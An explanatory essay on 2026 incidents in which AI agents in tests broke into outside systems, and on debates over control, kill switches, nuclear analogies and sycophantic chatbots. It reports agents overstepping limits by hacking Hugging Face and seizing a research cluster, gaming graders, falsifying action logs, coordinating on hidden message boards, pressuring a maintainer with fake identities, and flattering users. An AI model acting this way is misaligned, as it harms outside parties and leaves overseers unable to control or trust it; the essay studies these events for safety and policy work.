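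The largest known case began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, without internet access. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible.

OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set,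 and they were looking for a way to trick the program that would grade their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they agreed the scope of their investigation with the company, which could also remove non-public information from their report. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had far more material than three people could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They can't rule out that the model misled them.

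OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and later took full administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. It says customer data at OpenAI was safe. None of this raised the agents' test scores, because most already had the answer the marking program required, and the program didn't run the further check they were trying to get past.

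Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs after the attack and found six in which its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one case, code that a model had published ran on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. The model wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

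OpenAI and Anthropic explained these similar events differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed rogue AI agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that both companies' models had taken unsanctioned actions in its own tests. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer noticed and refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm. The institute had allowed the agents to use the internet and had deliberately turned off safeguards against misuse.

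### The pauses that followed

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for the models it planned to release, put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and alignment. It also required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

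More cases emerged in September. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more instances of worrying behaviour and said that development could not responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

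On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran the scripts and that OpenAI was unsure why it wrote them. One possible cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, so a safety measure may have contributed to the behaviour.

### Which premises now have evidence

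There is now strong evidence that AI systems can pursue something other than what their developers intended. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that training then reinforced the cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack.

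The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, concludes that the agents in all these cases were trying to complete their tasks, or to appear to complete them, and had no broader goal. The argument that people could lose control of AI does not depend on such a goal, so this conclusion is reassuring only to those who feared a conspiracy against humanity.

The evidence that AI systems seek resources and resist shutdown is mixed. Some OpenAI agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and passwords that might help the group. But they showed little sign of self-preservation. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, and some of these agents crashed their own runs. This fits the technical argument better than it fits the films, since the agents gave up their runs to help with the group's goal. But it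 doesn't show that AI systems will resist being switched off. The closest case is the agent that ignored an instruction and went on deleting emails, which is less serious than fighting a shutdown.

The incidents also show that AI agents can break into the systems of technically skilled companies, but not that they can stay there. None of these cases led to a lasting escape or a takeover, and the Institute for Security and Technology places them at level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control).

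Human oversight failed. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's security alarm came on 19 July, about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had applied it to these tests.

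The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, though only in small trials. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the marking program, not people. But people rely on the same records to learn what an agent has done.

The agents' own judgment did not offer much protection either. They often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code but continued after another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

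### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they deny that capable systems must also become powerful, meaning able to change the world around them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep very capable systems from gaining power, whereas many safety researchers doubt that people can do this and so try to make sure that such systems would use power well.

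Narayanan and Kapoor propose to do this with methods engineers already use elsewhere. A company can give each system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour and install a circuit breaker that halts the system at a set threshold. They put less trust in alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the model. They also don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking.

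Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies adopt technology step by step. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system might also behave well until it had gained power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it.

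Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

The July attack counts against part of this case. Narayanan and Kapoor expected faults to show up in early tests, before anyone gave a system access to anything important. In July, the agents did the damage during the test itself, using access nobody had given them. But OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure under the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, which supports the view that a great deal depends on the controls around a model.

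Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they disagree with security experts who think decades-old precautions will always be enough. They think keeping control of more capable agents will require new research, better tools and changes in how companies are run, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace.

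Kapoor and Narayanan are warier of drastic government action. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued in May 2026 against restrictions based on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, and recommended spreading defences across society. They were writing mainly about misuse, but this remedy can also help against loss of control, because a computer system that is hard for criminals to break into is also harder for a disobedient AI agent to break into.

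Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company more directly. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that OpenAI neglected basic engineering, and that talk of rogue machines lets it escape responsibility while making its products look unstoppable. In her account, the company needs controlling, much as some of the British respondents thought in 2019. She is right that the word "rogue" can hide a manager's decision. But even if OpenAI was negligent, the agents' behaviour was still unintended, and the company still has to bring them under control.

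### How safety researchers reply

Many safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, these researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which will make alignment harder, and expect more capable agents to cause more frequent and more damaging incidents. OpenAI's monitoring would be much less useful against agents that reason covertly, because it depends on reading their reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

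Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked at a conference in November how people can forever keep power over entities far more powerful than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people shouldn't let AI systems become that powerful. But OpenAI's agents gained control of a research cluster because a barrier the company had tested beforehand failed, not because the company decided to give them control.

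The main disagreement is therefore about whether methods of control will improve as fast as the systems they have to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about what happened in July, when better precautions would probably have been enough. But those events are weak evidence about a system that can recognise a monitor and conceal its plans from it. The normal-technology view will be more plausible if companies run the known controls everywhere and serious incidents stop even as models improve, and less plausible if agents keep getting past controls that independent experts had judged adequate.

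### Can people just switch it off?

People could switch off the AI systems of 2026 once they knew what to switch off. The attack on Hugging Face tailed off as many of the agents' runs ended, including those of the main coordinators. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs after its alarm on 19 July and locked away the main model's weights. Its later pauses in training show that a company can also stop training if it wants to.

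But an off switch doesn't help people who don't know that anything is wrong. In early July, while repairing a fault the agents had caused, OpenAI wiped their message board without realising its importance. By 8 July the agents had built another. To shut such a group down for good, someone has to know which agents belong to it and what they have left behind for others to find.

A more capable system might also copy itself to computers that its developer can't reach, so the developer's switch would stop only one copy. OpenAI's account of the July attack doesn't describe any such copying. A system might also prevent a shutdown by making it too disruptive. A hospital that depended on AI for its daily work could not turn it off without endangering patients, and gradual disempowerment would put much of society in a similar position. Even OpenAI, which had only research to lose, says that its response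 to the attack came at significant cost.

thezvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that two American politicians, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with advanced models that escape their safeguards. The government already has a crude kill switch in export controls, which, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. But withdrawing a model from customers doesn't necessarily stop its developer from running it. The main model in the July attack was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release.

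OpenAI eventually wants its most severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. That makes sense for agents that work overnight and much faster than any engineer. But it would also give a machine another important decision, and this is what many people mean by losing control.

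## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

The comparison with nuclear weapons helps people think about how much harm AI might do and how rival countries might behave. It is less useful for working out how to restrict AI, because software is much easier to copy and hide than plutonium. It is almost no help in understanding loss of control, since a bomb doesn't act against its owner.

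People who make the comparison may be claiming any of these things:

- AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war.
- Countries are racing to build it, as the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build bombs.
- Nobody can uninvent it.
- It needs international control.
- No private company should own it.
- Humanity survived the bomb, so it will survive AI.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, a person who thinks AI is far less deadly than a nuclear bomb may still believe that countries are racing to build AI.

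### AI in nuclear command

Whether AI should have any part in launching nuclear weapons is a separate question. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in crises simulated by King's College London. But it argues that any government is very unlikely to let AI decide on a launch, because political leaders don't give away their most important decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have that authority.

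The main concern in the commentary is that AI will make people more likely to start a war. For example, missiles that use AI to steer around defences could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide on a response, instead of 15 to 30.

AI may also influence a launch decision without making it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan for a military network that would connect to nuclear command and use AI to help organise and analyse information. A president could keep the final decision and still depend on AI to know what was happening. Two researchers interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez also discuss the danger that AI might help one country find and destroy all of another's nuclear weapons, leaving it unable to retaliate. These uses of AI could make nuclear war more likely even if AI were nothing like a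 nuclear weapon.

### The 2023 statement and the people who rejected it

The best-known version of the comparison is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center, a nonprofit research organisation, published it on 30 May 2023 with more than 300 signatories, as Fortune (2023) reported. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

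The word "alongside" in the statement could mean that AI and nuclear weapons deserve equal priority or just that they belong on the same list. The statement doesn't claim that AI works like a bomb or that the two are equally dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a stronger claim in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, saying that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort.

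A few days later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Some people seem to have agreed without thinking extinction was likely, since half put the chance of AI causing it by 2100 at about 15% or less, and the most common answer was about 1%.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the reasons given by the 342 people who disagreed with the statement in a follow-up survey of a new sample. Of these, 36% said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. Another 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet, and 8.8% said people would keep it under control. Some gave more than one reason. The sample came from an online panel and the results are unweighted, so these percentages may not hold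 for the whole country.

Many commenters rejected the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote, and another found it "a little extreme". They didn't necessarily oppose work on AI safety, since someone can think AI is less urgent than nuclear war and still want researchers to study it. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but its survey can't show whether this one did.

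The objection that AI isn't dangerous yet has become weaker since 2023, when one respondent said that AI was just taking information and rewriting it. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. A break-in is far less serious than extinction, but it shows how quickly a judgment based on current systems can go out of date.

### Where the technologies differ

The table compares the two technologies, drawing mainly on Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) and Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

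| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Destruction, though the same science also supplies power | Many uses in most industries |
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, though better algorithms reduce the need for them |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
| Detection | Nuclear materials leave measurable traces | No agreed test shows whether a model is dangerous |
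| Civil and military use | Power stations can do without bomb-grade material | The same model can serve both |
| Developer | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Source of danger | Human decisions and accidents | Human decisions, accidents and the system's own behaviour |

Nuclear inspectors can look for particular materials and activities. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so enrichment to that level is a warning sign. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no such dividing line, because a model that helps a chemist design a medicine might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

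Physical measurements also make nuclear treaties easier to check. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an instrument that shows whether an AI model will deceive its owner. Researchers can partly examine a model's internal processing, but experts don't yet accept the results as conclusive.

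AI also differs from nuclear weapons in the number of developers. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A government could take over some of these companies, but it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. Anyone who has a downloaded model can also remove its safeguards cheaply by training it a little further.

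### A bomb doesn't pick its own lock

The last row of the table matters most to technical safety. A nuclear bomb can go off by accident or explode with more force than its designers expected, but it can't make a plan, recognise an inspector or try to escape.

The United States fits its nuclear weapons with coded locks called permissive action links, and it shared the technology with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, has called for an equivalent for AI. But a warhead's lock only has to stop people, such as a thief or a disobedient officer, while a lock on an AI agent also has to stop the agent itself. OpenAI's barriers failed to do that in July 2026.

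The nuclear comparison fits misuse much better than loss of control. A government that fears terrorists can try to keep both plutonium and dangerous AI models away from them. But if it thinks of AI only as a weapon, it may conclude that the danger is over once it has the most capable systems. Good security would keep thieves away from a misaligned system, but the officials running it might still lose control of it.

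### Could anyone calculate the danger?

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons can do, but there is no comparable evidence for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023) wrote in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. Even the incidents of 2026 provide little information about how many people AI could kill.

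Some safety researchers want a calculation like the one physicists made about the first atomic bombs. The physicists asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy from fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

The answer depended on whether fusion would add energy to the hot air faster than radiation carried it away. If it didn't, the air would cool and the reaction would die out. A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that the energy losses would exceed the gains at any temperature. Reaching the temperatures in question would also take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration.

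This was a good safety argument because the scientists described exactly how the disaster would have to happen and compared quantities they could calculate. But it wasn't a proof. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

A more famous number from this story, three in a million, is doubtful. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, but notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account.

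*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) nevertheless proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that an extremely capable AI escapes human control. It calls the Compton story apocryphal and puts the threshold at three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Buck's account.

The paper also considers what happens if people face the risk repeatedly. If control fails with probability p on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance of keeping control through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk every month, the chance of keeping control for ten years is about 30%.

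But researchers have not agreed on how to calculate p. The AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark said he had made a calculation like Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Rethink Priorities cites well-known people whose estimates of extinction risk range from 2% to over 90%. Physicists who disagree about a nuclear reaction can measure it. To calculate p, researchers would need to know what goals training will produce in systems that don't exist yet, and how often people would notice a bad goal.

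The American bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the physicists who designed it had overlooked reactions involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the explosion killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) uses the case to show that a model can fail even in a serious experiment whose stakes are known to be high.

Any estimate of a tiny risk has to allow for such mistakes. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but the calculation has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

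AI companies mostly test what each model can do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research. Such tests are worth doing, but they don't show that a more capable model would be safe, just as checking that one bomb is too small to ignite the air doesn't show that a bigger one would be safe.

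### International control

Nobody can uninvent the nuclear bomb, but most countries don't have one, partly because governments control the materials. So a technology can sometimes be controlled even after it has been invented. Controlling AI is harder once a developer has released a model's weights, but governments could still prevent companies from training more dangerous models.

Nuclear history can be useful even if nuclear policies won't work for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on that history for lessons about AI. She found that they use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to warn against approaches that failed and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to resemble a bomb closely. But Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for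 AI, so her review would have missed most people who tried the comparison and gave it up.

One of the failures she discusses is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. The plan would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

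According to one study in Hatz's review, rivals won't consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. If the United States proposed a limit on AI while it was ahead, China might see the proposal much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The study also argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

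Supporters of international control of AI often suggest an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 1957 the IAEA has promoted peaceful nuclear energy and checked that countries don't divert materials to weapons. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have pointed to it as a model.

Afina and Lewis reply that IAEA inspectors can find tiny traces of nuclear material, whereas AI is essentially software. They would prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the release of AI products, together with an international scientific body like the UN's climate panel. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't do without. They don't think chips qualify, because smugglers already get them into China and Chinese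 companies may learn to make equally good ones.

The critics are right that no agency could find every copy of a model, but an agency that only checked the largest training projects wouldn't need to. Hatz cites a study which argues that inspectors could check those projects by focusing on chips, provided that governments develop the methods in advance. The critics' proposed rules about releasing products wouldn't have covered the July attack, because the main model involved was internal.

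Rules for nuclear power may be easier to adapt to AI than weapons treaties. Some works in Hatz's review recommend requiring AI developers, like operators of nuclear plants, to show that certain risks stay below a set limit. This would put the burden of proof on the company, but regulators would struggle to decide what counts as proof without an agreed way to calculate the risk of losing control.

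### Racing and deterrence

Most scholars in Hatz's review don't call the competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many peaceful uses, but they see possible arms races in its military applications.

A country doesn't have to match its rival's nuclear arsenal to deter an attack. China has about 600 warheads and the United States has 3,700, but 600 is enough to make attacking China very dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is different because its value grows gradually with its performance. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead.

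Political leaders tend to assume that falling behind in AI means losing everything, according to the AI Frontiers commentary. Even if this belief is wrong, it could make them race harder than they did over nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers, and later more missiles, than the United States, but both "gaps" turned out to be imaginary.

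Racing makes technical safety harder because developers who fear losing have less time for tests. Better safety research might not fully solve this. In a model that Hatz describes, investing in safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 to restrain a race for superintelligence through deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still strike back. The three call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage it from trying.

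A country can see that missiles have hit its cities, but it may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. It might attack a harmless data centre or wait until it is too late. The plan includes measures to reduce these dangers, such as openness about data centres and clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate. Even if deterrence worked between governments, it would not make an AI system obey the government that owned it, though it might give researchers more time to solve that problem.

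### Should a private company own it?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson defended the government's position with the nuclear comparison, in a column quoted by Gruber (2026). If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson argued, the United States would have had good reason to destroy that company. He admitted that current AI doesn't rival the military's power, but said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to become that powerful. Thompson concluded that Anthropic had to let Congress and the president decide how its models are used.

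The journalist Nilay Patel called this a case for fascism. Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations, because voters elect the government, not the heads of defence suppliers.

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, replied to Thompson in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He thought the military could reasonably refuse to buy from Anthropic, because it can't let a supplier switch off something it depends on in a war. But he objected to the threat to ruin the company for refusing to sell on the government's terms.

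Patel gave two reasons why the nuclear comparison fails. The first is that a bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialisation, which also produced terrible weapons. Free societies banned or regulated particular weapons and uses without giving the government control of every factory. The second is that Anthropic has competitors, so the government could buy from one of them. He conceded that an organisation shouldn't be a private company if it alone could build armies of robots and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world.

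He and Thompson thus disagree partly about how many companies will be able to build the most powerful systems. But banning harmful uses works best when somebody has chosen the use, and nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face.

Some people favour public ownership for other reasons. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the companies into government agencies that provide AI as a public good. Altman has wondered whether advanced AI should be a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

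Public ownership would settle who gives the orders, but government researchers would still have to make the systems follow them. The researchers might feel less commercial pressure but also work in greater secrecy. Secrecy didn't keep Soviet spies out of the atomic bomb project, and one author in Hatz's review expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak even under similar security.

### Humanity survived the bomb

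The investment firm a16z points out that nuclear weapons have not destroyed humanity in about 80 years. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues more generally that societies have always eventually governed disruptive technologies through new rules and institutions, though he thinks AI still carries a small risk of catastrophe.

Humanity's survival through 80 years with nuclear weapons is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of a nuclear war that ended humanity had been 1% every year, we would still have had a 45% chance of surviving those 80 years. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 92%. Our survival makes the lower risk more believable, but it doesn't rule out the higher one. Also, only survivors could make this argument, whether the risk was high or low.

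The record also depends on what people did to reduce the danger. They negotiated treaties, inspected nuclear plants and built forces that could survive a first strike. Hendrycks used the same history to argue for a comparable effort on AI. One of those treaties, New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, has since expired, in February 2026.

Avoiding nuclear war has sometimes depended on one person. When an early-warning system reported five American missiles, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not telling his superiors. Dwarkesh Patel uses the case to argue that AI systems need a robust sense of right and wrong. A perfectly obedient machine in Petrov's place would have passed on the alarm. But safety researchers fear a system that overrides its instructions whenever its own judgment differs.

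## Are deepfakes and harmful chatbots failures of safety?

Chatbots that flatter people or feed their delusions are often a failure of technical safety, because training produced behavior their developers didn't intend. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, videos or voices made with AI, are mostly cases of misuse instead. The software does what its user wants, such as making a fake nude picture of a teacher or imitating a grandson's voice to ask for money. A system that followed instructions better would be more effective at both.

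People often treat deepfakes and harmful chatbots as the same problem, perhaps because both involve deception and many of the victims are young. Campaigners have a reason to stress the young victims. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work in advocacy, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and found that jobs and children were the themes most likely to mobilise them.

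### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy can arise without anyone wanting it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the score usually combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. Developers decide how much each signal counts.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she will leave her job next week to sell her paintings and has one month of savings. A frank answer would suggest selling a few paintings first, while a flattering one would call her brave and tell her to go ahead.

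| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, helpfulness and safety | 8 | 5 |
| User approval | 4 | 9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 6 | 7 |

In this example, the flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than 37.5% of the total. Over a huge number of training conversations, the model may then learn a general habit of agreeing with people, and so agree with a man who says his neighbours are spying on him.

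A user's approval is a poor proxy for what is good for them when the harm comes later. The painter clicks "thumbs up" today and runs out of money next month, but she doesn't go back to change her rating.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The new version flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

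The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which Willison quotes on his blog, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

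OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But a trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect whether the model tries too hard to please them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, so it released the update.

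The safety tests that could have stopped the release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. So the company had prepared much better for misuse than for a model that harmed well-meaning people. It has since promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

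This was an alignment failure by the usual definition. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but the update made its model more sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

OpenAI was able to reverse the fault within days because the flattery was blatant and users complained, so the quick reversal doesn't show that the fault was trivial. A slighter tendency to agree might have pleased the same test users and stayed in place for years.

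### What flattery does to the people who receive it

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes an experiment in which people talked live with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot about a conflict in their own lives. The researchers adjusted the results for participants' personality, demographics, attitude to AI and experience with it.

People who had talked to the sycophantic version were about 1.06 points surer, on the study's rating scale, that they had been in the right. They also rated themselves 0.51 points less likely to try to repair the relationship, though the true effect probably lies between 0.25 and 0.78 points.

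The same people rated the sycophantic answers 0.38 points higher and were 0.51 points more willing to use the chatbot again. A developer who trained on those ratings, or a company that judged its product by how many users came back, would make the mistake of favoring the version that left people less inclined to reconcile.

But the experiment measured what people said they would do, and being willing to come back after one conversation is very different from being dependent. We can't infer from it how often flattery leads to delusions or self-harm.

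### What families allege and what courts have decided

The best-known lawsuit over such harm is Raine v. OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to Courthouse News, his parents allege that it became his "suicide coach" and was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and defective design.

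OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* describes the court filing in which the company says that he broke its terms of use, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, and that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. The chat logs it cites are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account against them.

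OpenAI uses "misuse" to mean that Adam used the product in a way its terms prohibit, whereas safety researchers use the word with poisoners and fraudsters in mind. The researchers try to keep AI from helping such people, but a suicidal boy needs a different kind of help.

A single judge in San Francisco is now handling Raine together with other cases. The group grew from 12 cases in early 2026 to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Grouping the cases saves work and is not a ruling on their merits. The families' allegations were still unproven at that date.

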